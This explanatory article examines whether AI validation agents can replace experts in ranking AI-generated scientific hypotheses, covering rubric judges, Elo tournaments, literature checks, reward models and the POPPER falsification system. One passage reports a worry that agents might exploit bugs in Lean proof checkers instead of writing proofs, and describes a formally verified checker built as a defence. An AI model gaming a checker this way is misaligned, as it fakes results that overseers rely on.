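# Can automated validation agents stand in for experts in judging AI-generated scientific hypotheses?

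## What is a validation agent, and what is it meant to replace?

A validation agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects scientific hypotheses. A hypothesis is a testable claim about the world that could turn out to be false, such as "blocking protein X slows scarring in the liver." For most of the history of science, people both proposed hypotheses and decided which ones were worth testing. AI systems now propose some hypotheses, faster than laboratories can test them, and researchers have begun to hand over part of the decision about which to test as well. How far a validation agent can replace an expert in that decision depends largely on what the agent is expected to do.

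Suppose a research group wants a treatment for liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. It asks an AI system for drug targets, which are molecules in the body, usually proteins, that a drug could act on. Overnight, the system returns 300 candidates, each with a page of argument and references. The group has the staff, cells and money to test five of them this year. A liver biologist would need 100 hours to read the list at twenty minutes per candidate, and the group would probably want a second biologist's opinion too. A validation agent could score all 300 candidates in a morning.

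The system that proposed the 300 targets is the generator. Generators and validation agents both usually run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict how a text continues, so it can answer questions, summarize papers and write code. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an AI agent as such a model together with a goal and the tools to pursue it, such as databases or the ability to run programs. The simplest validation agent is an LLM judge, a model prompted to score or compare hypotheses. It uses almost no tools and gives only an opinion. Other validation agents look up sources or run statistical tests. The group might also keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must judge or approve a step before the work goes on. For example, the agent could cut the list to twenty, and the biologist would then choose the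 five.

In a similar real case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. Google DeepMind reports that he chose two candidates based on his reading and decades of experience, while Co-Scientist, the company's system for generating, criticizing and ranking hypotheses, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted cell regeneration. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only five drugs, one expert and one disease, and the account comes from the system's maker. Many drugs that work in cells fail in patients. Because Co-Scientist acted as both generator and validation agent, we also cannot tell whether it did better because it had better ideas or because it ranked its ideas better.

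### Merit and truth

Researchers use "validation" to mean two things. One is rating a hypothesis's merit, or how novel, feasible, plausible and important it looks before anyone tests it. The other is establishing whether the hypothesis is true, which requires a test result. In the fibrosis example, giving protein X a score of eight out of ten is a rating of merit, while switching off its gene in liver cells and measuring the scar tissue is a test of the hypothesis.

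The literature often doesn't distinguish between the two. *Scientific Hypothesis Generation and Validation*, a survey (Kulkarni, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025), lists crowd consensus scores, simulated laboratory conditions, predictive models and expert feedback all under validation. A reader who learns only that a system "validated" its hypotheses therefore knows very little about them.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, mostly in computing, distinguishes novelty-as-judged from novelty-as-valid. The first describes an idea that a panel rates as new and interesting, and the second an idea that proves to be new and true after checking and testing. Nobody can check whether a hypothesis is correct when it is first proposed, so the field uses a rating instead. That rating can be wrong because the idea is not new,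 such as a claim about protein X that a journal published in 1994, or because the idea is new but false. Only nine of the 24 working systems in the survey came with any described method for checking novelty. That count is rough, since a second coder, who read only abstracts, agreed with the first on six of ten systems.

An LLM judge could therefore replace the biologist's opinion of the 300 targets, but not the experiment. Its score is a proxy, an easily obtained substitute, for the expert's score, which is itself only a forecast of the outcome. Agreement with experts therefore does not by itself show that a validation agent picks hypotheses that survive testing. An agent could match the experts perfectly and repeat all of their mistakes, or it could disagree with them because it forecasts outcomes better, which is one reading of the Peltz case.

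### Why automate the scoring?

The main reason is that ideas have become easier to produce, but experiments have not become easier to run. In September 2026, a team from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group published *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), which combined about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific models and a survey of scientists. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 41 percent of the 637 scientists surveyed said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages such as physical experiments and data collection.

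These are self-reports, and the team recruited the scientists through online panels, so the sample may contain too many heavy users of AI. The survey also did not measure how good the waiting hypotheses are, though Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that he suspects many are worth considering. If most are good, a validation agent needs to rank them so that the best go first, whereas if most are bad, it needs to filter them out, and an agent may be useful for one task and poor at the other.

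Expert time is the other scarce resource. The surveyed scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but they spent some of that time checking its outputs. Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 89 percent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three quarters a week. The checking is also hard to delegate to a junior colleague. Vivek Natarajan, one of the leaders of Co-Scientist, told Google DeepMind that a single hallucinated claim (one a model makes that its source, data or experiment does not support) on page ten can invalidate an entire output, and that finding it can take a scientist with deep expertise.

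Codreanu favors scoring systems that weigh feasibility, novelty and expected value, but he told Gamble that the difficulty is deciding what to optimize. A hypothesis that is easy to test may add little, while one that is expensive and uncertain may be far more valuable if true. Even accurate scores can't settle the choice between them, because it depends on what the laboratory wants.

Many scientists already ask a model for its opinion, with or without a formal scoring system. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Scientists exploring directions often asked the model what to investigate. Those developing a specific question typically brought their own idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it, which made ChatGPT an informal LLM judge.

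### The range of checks, from proof to opinion

An opinion is the weakest of several possible checks on a hypothesis. Ding and colleagues rank these checks in eight tiers, based on whether passing guarantees that the claim is true and whether a system could pass without being right. Five of the tiers matter most here.

| Check | Example | What a pass establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
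| Formal proof | A computer verifies every step of a theorem | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim |
| Executable test | An equation predicts data held back from the search | The equation fits those data | Whether it is the true law, or one of many that fit |
| Physical experiment | Liver cells scar less without protein X | The effect occurred in that sample | Why it occurred, and whether patients would benefit |
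| Expert opinion | A liver biologist rates protein X eight out of ten | A knowledgeable person finds it promising | Whether it is true |
| Model opinion | An LLM judge rates protein X eight out of ten | The model gives a high score to this text | Whether an expert would agree, and whether it is true |

The full ladder has a tier between experiments and expert opinion for checks against cited sources, and another for scoring models trained to imitate a better check. Checking sources is useful, but a hypothesis can still be the wrong conclusion to draw from correctly cited papers.

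An executable test ranks above a physical experiment because the order reflects how automatic a check is and how hard it is to game, not how much it can reveal about a given question. For protein X, a program can test whether patients in an existing dataset who have more of the protein also have more scarring, but only an experiment can show what happens when somebody blocks it.

Parts of a single hypothesis can also be validated to different degrees. If a generator proposes that blocking protein X slows scarring because it suppresses a certain immune cell, the experiment may confirm that scarring slows without testing the explanation. Ding and colleagues warn that the well-checked part of a result tends to make the unchecked part seem more credible.

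### Where a machine check suffices

In mathematics, a machine can settle whether a proof is correct. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read in a day, but by the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified it as correct.

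They could do so because the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, which must accept a proof before it counts as valid. Since the kernel might contain a bug, mathematicians also run proofs through other, independently written checkers. The log *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors and that the kernel rejected none.

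The Lean and Mathlib communities applied four criteria. The statement of the hypothesis had to be correct, the code had to compile, the code had to prove that exact statement, and the checkers had to accept the proof. Computers checked the last three. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Expert judgement was therefore still needed for a short definition, but not for the other 17 million lines.

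Keeping such a check secure still takes work. Breitner writes that during 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. He had not seen an agent try this without being asked. He still built a checker with a formal proof that, assuming the standard axioms of set theory, it cannot accept a false proof. His checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

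Most empirical hypotheses have no comparable check. A computer can check a proof because everything that determines its validity is in the file. Whether blocking protein X slows liver scarring depends on how livers respond, and no text contains the answer until somebody has done the experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where a check costs almost nothing and is often immediate, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partially informative. A failed test of protein X might mean that the hypothesis is false, or that the dose was too low. Automation helps with some of these problems, but cells still need time to grow.

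Automated checks exist for some empirical claims, but Ding and colleagues point out that these checks need a published finding that the system has not seen, a suitable dataset, or a statistical test that can run now. A new hypothesis that lacks all of these cannot be checked until someone runs the experiment. When the fibrosis group chooses five targets from 300, it will rely mostly on opinion, and the practical question is whether that opinion should come from the biologist, the model or both.

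### How to measure a validation agent

Researchers compare a validation agent with experts by measuring agreement, which is how closely two raters' scores or choices match. They also compare the agent's scores with real-world outcomes. They use the same few measures for both comparisons.

**Correlation** is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If an expert scores four targets 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the agent scores them 5, 6, 7 and 8, the correlation is 1, because the agent's scores rise in step with the expert's. If the agent had given 8, 7, 6 and 5, it would be −1. A value near 0 would mean no consistent relation. Highly correlated scores can still differ. In the first example, a laboratory that tested every target scoring above 4 would test two targets using the expert's scores and all four using the agent's.

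**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of hypothesis pairs in which the agent prefers the same hypothesis as the expert, or the one that did better when tested. Four hypotheses make six pairs. An agent that chooses correctly in five of them has a pairwise accuracy of 83 percent, while random guessing would average 50 percent.

The remaining measures apply when the agent passes or rejects each hypothesis and somebody later learns which ones were true. For example, suppose an agent judges twenty hypotheses, four true and sixteen false, and passes seven, of which three are true and four are false.

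- **Sensitivity** is the share of true hypotheses that the agent passes, here three of four, or 75 percent. Measuring it means testing hypotheses that the agent rejected, which a laboratory short of capacity has little reason to do.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of false hypotheses that the agent passes, here four of sixteen, or 25 percent. Each of those four is a false positive.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of passed hypotheses that are true, here three of seven, or 43 percent.

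More than half of the passed hypotheses in this example are false, although a false positive rate of 25 percent is easily misread as meaning that only a quarter are. The laboratory pays to test what the agent passes, so positive predictive value is the figure most relevant to its budget. That value falls as true hypotheses become rarer among the proposals, even if the agent judges them as well as before.

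## How does a validation agent arrive at a score?

A validation agent has to turn a written argument into a number or a rank before it can pass or reject a hypothesis. Agents that do not run statistical tests mostly do this in one of four ways: they score against a rubric, hold a tournament of paired comparisons, check claims against the literature, or apply a reward model trained on experts' preferences. Many systems combine several of these, and a high score means something different under each method.

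### A judge with a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria with a scale for each. In the simplest design, the developers put the rubric and the hypothesis into a prompt, and an LLM judge scores each criterion. BioDisco, a system that proposes and revises biomedical hypotheses, has a judge of this kind, called the critic (Ke, George and colleagues, 2025, *BIODISCO*). The critic receives the hypothesis, some relevant literature, and a background summary of under 150 words that another agent has written from articles in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. It scores four criteria from 0 (no merit) to 5 (exceptional), explains each score in a sentence, and gives a total out of 20.

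- **Novelty:** does the hypothesis introduce ideas that are not in the background summary?
- **Relevance:** how well does it fit the background and the supporting evidence?
- **Significance:** how far could it advance biology or clinical practice?
- **Verifiability:** can current methods test it reliably?

One topic was the role of a receptor protein, GPR153, in injured blood vessels. BioDisco proposed that active GPR153 promotes inflammation through a particular signaling pathway, and that this thickens the vessel's inner lining after an injury. The critic gave the hypothesis 4 for novelty, 5 for relevance, 4 for significance and 4 for verifiability, a total of 17.

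That total rates the hypothesis's merit and does not mean it has an 85 percent chance of being right. The critic judges novelty by comparing the hypothesis with only a short summary, so an old idea can score 5 if the summary leaves it out. The total also gives the four criteria equal weight, which may not suit a laboratory that can only afford easy tests.

The score has no fixed unit. An LLM writes a score as it writes any other text, by predicting a likely continuation, and the critic's prompt contains no sample hypotheses to show what deserves a 3 or a 5. The prescribed format also puts each score before its explanation, so the model is justifying a number it has already written.

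Scores from such a judge can also bunch together. Ke and colleagues used a similar judge to score five versions of their system on 100 topics, on a scale from 0 to 3. The four multi-agent versions averaged between 2.56 and 2.66 overall, and relevance was almost always scored 3. A laboratory that must choose five targets from 300 learns little from a judge that gives nearly all of them the same high score. Ke and colleagues concluded that such ratings may miss finer differences, and relied mainly on paired comparisons.

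### A tournament of paired comparisons

In a paired comparison, the judge picks the better of two hypotheses, so it needs no fixed scale. Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses this way after its reflection agent, acting as a peer reviewer, has reviewed them. The agent first does a quick review without web search and discards hypotheses that are plainly flawed, unoriginal or unsafe. It then reviews the rest more fully, with a literature search.

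The ranking agent then receives the research goal, the criteria, two hypotheses and their reviews. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) includes example prompts for this step. One contains an instruction to ignore any numerical scores in the reviews, because they may not be comparable across reviews. The agent compares lower-ranked hypotheses in a single turn. For top-ranked ones, it simulates a debate in which a panel of experts summarizes, questions and criticizes both hypotheses, usually for three to five turns, and then names a winner.

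Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, found that the debate prompt ranked high-quality hypotheses more accurately than a simple comparison prompt and was less affected by which hypothesis came first. The debate may bring out considerations that a single answer would miss, but it does not supply independent opinions, because Gemini 2.0 models wrote the lines of every "expert".

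A list of 300 targets contains 44,850 possible pairs, too many to debate, so the system favors matches between similar hypotheses and matches that involve new or highly ranked ones. It turns the results into ratings with the Elo system, which comes from chess. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200. If its current rating is A and its opponent's is B, its expected score in a match is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

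Suppose a hypothesis rated 1,300 meets one rated 1,200. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so E is 1/1.56, or 0.64. The system expects the favorite to win 64 percent of such matches. After the match, the rating changes according to the result:

New rating = A + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. With K = 32, the favorite gains 32 × 0.36, or 11.5 points, if it wins and drops 32 × 0.64, or 20.5 points, if it loses. The drop is larger than the gain because an upset carries more information than an expected result.

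In this standard version, one hypothesis gains exactly the points the other loses. Since all of them start at 1,200, the average stays at 1,200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. A rating therefore measures how a hypothesis ranks within one pool, according to one judge. A fibrosis target rated 1,500 is not necessarily better than a target rated 1,400 in another tournament, and no rating marks the point at which a hypothesis becomes worth testing. Ke and colleagues also object that Elo provides no estimate of uncertainty, so a rating of 1,300 looks the same after three matches as after fifty.

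### Do Co-Scientist's ratings track anything else?

In the 2025 paper, Gottweis and colleagues compared the ratings with correct answers on the hardest part of GPQA, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal, grouped its responses by Elo rating in steps of 50 points, and calculated the share of correct responses in each group. Since some groups might contain easier questions, they also had Gemini 2.0 answer every question 32 times as a baseline for difficulty. Higher-rated responses were correct more often, and the top-rated response was correct for 78.4 percent of the questions.

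So the ratings carry some information about correctness, at least for questions with known answers. The 78.4 percent is harder to interpret because it depends on both the quality of the responses and how well the tournament ranked them. If most responses to a question were correct, a randomly chosen one would usually be correct too. Exam questions also differ from new hypotheses, because a model may already have learned the science that settles an exam question.

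The comparison with expert preference was much smaller. Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 research goals. For 11 of these goals, the experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4, without knowing which system had produced which. Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than the 2.5 that random ranking would give. It scored 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues write that the experts' preferences appear to agree with the Elo ratings, but that reliable conclusions need larger studies. The agreement concerns the order of a few systems across 11 goals, and does not show that experts would prefer the higher-rated of two individual hypotheses.

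Co-Scientist's developers also used the ratings to argue that the system improves as it runs. Across 203 research goals, both the best rating and the average of the top ten rose from the earliest tenth of the hypotheses to the latest. On the 15 expert-written goals, Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually outscored the experts' best guesses. The system's own ranking agent decided the matches in both cases, so these results show only that later hypotheses did better by that agent's judgments. The 2025 paper warns that the ratings may favor attributes that do not match scientists' preferences, quality or accuracy.

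### Checking claims against the literature

A literature-grounded checker takes in a hypothesis and returns a verdict on each of its parts, with sources. It works in four steps:

1. Split the hypothesis into claims that each make sense alone.
2. Search for sources that bear on each claim.
3. Judge whether the sources support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
4. Decide whether a failed claim sinks the whole hypothesis or only a detail.

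Take the hypothesis that blocking protein X slows liver scarring because it suppresses a certain immune cell. A checker might return something like this invented example:

| Claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scarred livers contain more protein X | Two studies of patients' tissue | Supported |
| Protein X activates the immune cell | One study in mice | Weakly supported |
| The immune cell promotes scarring | Four studies for, one against | Disputed |
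| Blocking protein X slows scarring | Nothing | Open |

Co-Scientist's reflection agent runs what its developers call a deep verification review. It breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and sub-assumptions, evaluates each separately, and checks whether any false one is fundamental. In another review, the agent takes each finding in an article and checks whether we would see it if the hypothesis were true, and whether a better explanation already exists. Google DeepMind (2026) lists its sources as web search and specialized databases such as ChEMBL, which covers drug-like molecules, and UniProt, which covers proteins.

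The last row of the table is the difficult one because a new hypothesis contains at least one step that no source has established. A checker that required support for every claim would reject all new hypotheses. A checker can assess the premises, but judging the new step still depends on opinion or a test. An argument can also be weak even when each of its premises is well supported. If it needs four independent claims and each has a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 66 percent.

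Search greatly affects novelty scores. Gottweis and colleagues gave the reflection agent a set of published ideas, which should all score low for novelty. The agent gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. Because the set contained no new ideas, the test does not measure how often the agent mistakes a new idea for an old one.

Search improved judgments of correctness far less. On GPQA, it raised the reflection agent's area under the curve from 0.643 to 0.651. This measure is the probability that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even with search, the agent would score a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time. Search might help more elsewhere, because GPQA's questions were written to be hard to answer with a web search.

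An empty search also does not show that a hypothesis is new, only that the agent's queries found no match in the sources it searched. Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss earlier work behind a paywall. Scientists publish few of their failed experiments, so several laboratories may have tried blocking protein X and given up. An older paper may use another name for the protein, or the agent may find the right paper and wrongly dismiss it as irrelevant.

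Partial matches also require judgement. Co-Scientist proposed KIRA6, a compound that blocks a protein called IRE1α, as a treatment for acute myeloid leukemia. Its review found that researchers had already explored targeting IRE1α in this cancer, though not with KIRA6, and it rated the novelty as moderate. That seems reasonable, but a reviewer who considers the target the main idea could rate the novelty as low.

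### A reward model trained on experts' preferences

The three designs above can use a general-purpose model without further training. A reward model, by contrast, is trained to imitate particular judgements. Developers give it pairs of hypotheses, along with an expert's choice in each pair. The trained model can then take a single hypothesis and give it a numerical score.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to choices. In words, the probability that an expert prefers one hypothesis to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, and the probability approaches certainty as the gap widens. In symbols, if hypothesis A has score a and hypothesis B has score b:

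P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Here e is about 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A has a 0.73 probability of winning. Elo uses the same curve in different units, so a gap of 100 Elo points equals a gap of about 0.58 here and gives the higher scorer a 0.64 probability.

The reward model learns to assign scores from experts' choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the penalty for each pair as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's actual choice. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the expert chose A and 1.31 if the expert chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over all pairs.

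Adding 10 to every score would leave all of these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on pairs held back from training, its calibration and its effects in use. Calibration means that when the model gives a probability of 70 percent, the expert agrees about 70 percent of the time.

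Experts often rate hypotheses instead of choosing between pairs, but developers can convert the ratings into pairwise comparisons. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared the five hypotheses that each scientist had rated, which yields up to ten pairs per scientist. Because only the differences within each scientist's ratings count, strict and lenient raters can both contribute. The training also accounted for the size of each difference, and the model scored each criterion separately.

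The resulting score predicts what particular people would prefer. *TIGER* (2026) trained separate reward models for two PhD researchers, each of whom had rated 2,000 ideas. In further tests where language models supplied the ratings, a reward model trained on the target rater's preferences reproduced that rater's ordering 8 to 9 percentage points better than one trained on a different rater's. A fibrosis group that used a reward model trained on immunologists' ratings might therefore get an immunologist's ranking of its 300 targets.

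Bradley-Terry also assumes that one number can capture a preference, and that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C. Real preferences often break these assumptions, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes. An expert might prefer A to B for its novelty, B to C for its feasibility, and C to A for its importance.

The formula can also replace Elo in a tournament, without training a reward model. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) uses it to rank research proposals from paired comparisons, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Ke and colleagues used a version that estimates uncertainty and includes a term for presentation order. For novelty, that term was 0.80, meaning the judge would pick the first of two otherwise equal hypotheses 69 percent of the time. The figure was 61 percent for verifiability, and there was no clear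 effect for relevance or significance. Showing each pair in both orders would largely cancel this bias but double the number of comparisons.

### When the score steers the generator

In many systems, the score sorts finished hypotheses and also influences what the generator writes next. After BioDisco's critic scores a hypothesis, a reviewer agent identifies the criteria on which it is weakest and decides what further evidence to look up. A refiner agent then rewrites the hypothesis, and the critic scores it again, for up to three rounds.

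In the GPR153 case, the first rewrite raised the score from 17 to 19. The reviewer then turned to verifiability, the only criterion below 5. Two more rewrites left verifiability at 4 and the total at 19, but the final version linked GPR153 to four proteins that were not in the original. A hypothesis that depends on more claims is generally less likely to be true, and the critic's rubric has no criterion that would lower the score for this.

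The reviewer's instructions may have contributed. When no criterion scores 3 or below, the reviewer picks one that scores 4, giving novelty the highest priority and verifiability the lowest. Nine human experts later compared initial and revised hypotheses, and they rated the revised ones clearly higher on novelty but not consistently higher on verifiability. The improvement they recognized was therefore mainly in the quality the loop was set up to pursue. Ke and colleagues mention the risk of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target.

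Co-Scientist's loop is less direct. One agent writes new hypotheses based on the tournament's leaders, and another summarizes recurring criticisms from reviews and debates and adds the summary to the other agents' prompts. To limit the damage from bad feedback, revised hypotheses compete in the tournament instead of replacing the originals, and the generator uses the criticisms selectively. Even so, later hypotheses benefit from information about which arguments won earlier matches, so rising ratings alone cannot show whether the science improved or the arguments became better suited to this judge.

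Training the generator on the score changes the model itself. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), a generator called Scientific Thinker writes a group of ideas, and a trained judge compares every pair. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight, the judge makes 28 comparisons, and an idea that wins five of its seven gets a reward of 0.71. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce ideas like the winners. Because the reward is relative, the best idea in a worthless group can still get the maximum reward. Training can also pass any bias in the judge's choices on to the generator.

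A score used this way can no longer serve as independent evidence that the hypotheses have improved. Ding and colleagues make a similar point about research agents in general, arguing that self-critique helps them explore but does not guarantee an independent check of the claim. Finding out whether BioDisco's 19 was really better than its 17 would require a measure that played no part in the revisions, such as a blinded expert's rating or an experiment.

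## Can an agent test a hypothesis against data instead of giving an opinion?

Some validation agents do run tests. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced POPPER, a system that takes a hypothesis in plain language, works out what existing data should look like if it were true, writes and runs code to check, and then passes or fails the hypothesis. Under certain assumptions, the chance that it passes a false hypothesis stays below a limit the user sets in advance, a guarantee that an LLM judge's opinion cannot provide.

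### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

Many hypotheses are too general to test directly. One of the paper's examples is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signaling protein of the immune system. That sentence does not tell anyone which numbers to compare, so POPPER breaks the problem into rounds:

1. A design agent proposes a narrower claim that data could check, such as that ZAP70's activity rises and falls with that of interleukin-2 pathway genes across tissues. It sees the names and descriptions of the available tables and columns, but not the data.
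2. An LLM judge, the relevance checker, scores how strongly the narrower claim bears on the main hypothesis. If the score is too low, the design agent must propose another test.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis in Python and returns a p-value.
4. The system combines this p-value with the earlier ones. It stops when the evidence is strong enough or when it has used up its allowance of tests, which was three or five in the study.

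The null hypothesis is that there is no effect. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. A small p-value is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

POPPER is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that tests can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. In a summary for general readers, Huang and colleagues say that a hypothesis gains trust by surviving attempts to prove it wrong. The algorithm, however, tries to refute the null hypothesis. A claim about ZAP70 passes when POPPER rejects "ZAP70 has no effect on interleukin-2." This is ordinary statistical practice, but it means that failing to reject the null hypothesis only leaves the claim unsupported and does not refute it.

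### From p-values to a verdict

An agent that can keep testing a hypothesis until a result supports it will often accept false hypotheses. If it runs up to five independent tests of a false hypothesis and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, it will accept that hypothesis 23 percent of the time.

POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value into an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payout suggests that the null hypothesis is false.

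The general conversion is e = κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The figures in the paper's worked example match κ = 0.5, which gives:

e = 0.5 / √p

When the null hypothesis is true, a standard p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of 1/√p over that range is 2, so the e-value, which is half of 1/√p, averages 1, as the definition requires. A p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of exactly 1, and a larger p-value gives an e-value below 1, which counts against the scientific hypothesis.

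POPPER multiplies the e-values, like a gambler who stakes all the winnings on the next bet. Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 28 |

The hypothesis passes when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false positive rate the user will accept. For α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, and the hypothesis passes after the third test. For α = 0.1, the value Huang and colleagues used, the threshold is 10 and two tests are enough.

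If the null hypothesis is true, the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of reaching the 20-dollar threshold, because a gambler who starts with one dollar ends with one dollar or less on average. If the stake reached 20 dollars in more than 5 percent of games, those games alone would add more than 0.05 × 20, or one dollar, to the average, and losses in other games could not offset this because a stake cannot fall below zero. The 5 percent limit still holds if the gambler stops early, as long as the decision depends only on results so far, because no rule for when to leave a fair game makes it profitable.

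This protection makes it harder for a hypothesis to pass on a single test, which at α = 0.05 requires a p-value of about 0.0006 instead of the usual 0.05.

In the ZAP70 run, the first test gave a p-value of 1, which halved the product of the evidence to 0.5. The correlation across tissues gave a p-value of 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. The third test was not completed, and the fourth, on rare genetic variants, gave a p-value of 0.00047. The formula then gives a product of about 61. The paper prints 30.78, which fits if the incomplete test counted as a p-value of 1. Both figures are well above 10.

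### Error rates and the comparison with experts

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three sets of hypotheses. One set contained 86 hypotheses from DiscoveryBench, drawn from peer-reviewed research in six domains: sociology, biology, the humanities, economics, engineering and meta-science. The other two sets, which used 22 tables with about 85 million records, concerned whether particular genes regulate the immune signals interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. The team took the correct answers for these two sets from a laboratory screen that had turned genes up or down across the genome. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled columns of the data to remove any real relationship.

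With α = 0.1, the false positive rate should be no more than 10 percent.

| Version | Measure | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | False positive rate | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER | Sensitivity | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| No relevance checker | False positive rate | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Fisher's combined test | False positive rate | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

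The 10.3 percent is slightly over the limit, but within the variation between runs. Fisher's combined test, an older way to pool p-values, did much worse. It assumes the p-values are independent and does not allow for early stopping. POPPER still missed about four in ten true hypotheses. A general-purpose coding agent without POPPER's procedure missed far more, passing 38 percent of the true hypotheses in DiscoveryBench and at most 2 percent of those about genes.

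The false positive rate also depended heavily on the language model. On the interleukin-2 hypotheses, it was 3 percent with OpenAI's o1 and 78 percent with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model. Both used the same e-value arithmetic, so the difference must come from the tests the models designed and how they ran them.

The team also recruited computational biologists and bioinformaticians, all PhD holders or candidates, and nine completed the study. Each received two of 18 interleukin-2 hypotheses, half of them true, and used the same tables to decide whether each was valid. They could look up code and statistical methods but could not search for the biological answer or rely on the literature. POPPER's false positive rate and sensitivity were close to theirs. It finished 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

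The time saving is convincingly large. The claim of equal accuracy is weaker, because with only nine true and nine false hypotheses, a single answer shifts either rate by 11 percentage points, and a real difference could have gone undetected. The task also left out much of what experts contribute. A liver biologist judging protein X would normally draw on the literature and years of laboratory experience, while six of the nine participants had never done a laboratory experiment. The study shows that POPPER can compete with trained analysts at analyzing a given set of tables, which is a narrower task than judging a hypothesis.

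### What the guarantee leaves out

The limit on false positives holds if the narrower null hypothesis is true whenever the main one is, if the p-values are valid, and if the stopping rule looks only at past results. The last condition is easy to program, but the first two depend on the judgement of language models.

A correlation like the one for ZAP70 could come from confounding, in which a third factor produces a link between two others. Tissues with more immune cells will show more activity in many immune genes at once, including genes that have no effect on one another. A gene that does not regulate interleukin-2 could therefore still correlate with its pathway. The p-value would be correct as a test of correlation but misleading as evidence of regulation, and multiplying in further e-values would not fix that.

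The relevance checker is supposed to catch such tests, but its rubric rates a test's relevance, and a correlation can be highly relevant without meeting the theorem's condition. The checker was also more lenient than three of the paper's authors, rating about 85 percent of 90 proposed tests as strongly relevant, compared with their 77 percent. The correlation between its scores and theirs was 0.55. POPPER still relies on an LLM judge at the step that connects the data to the hypothesis.

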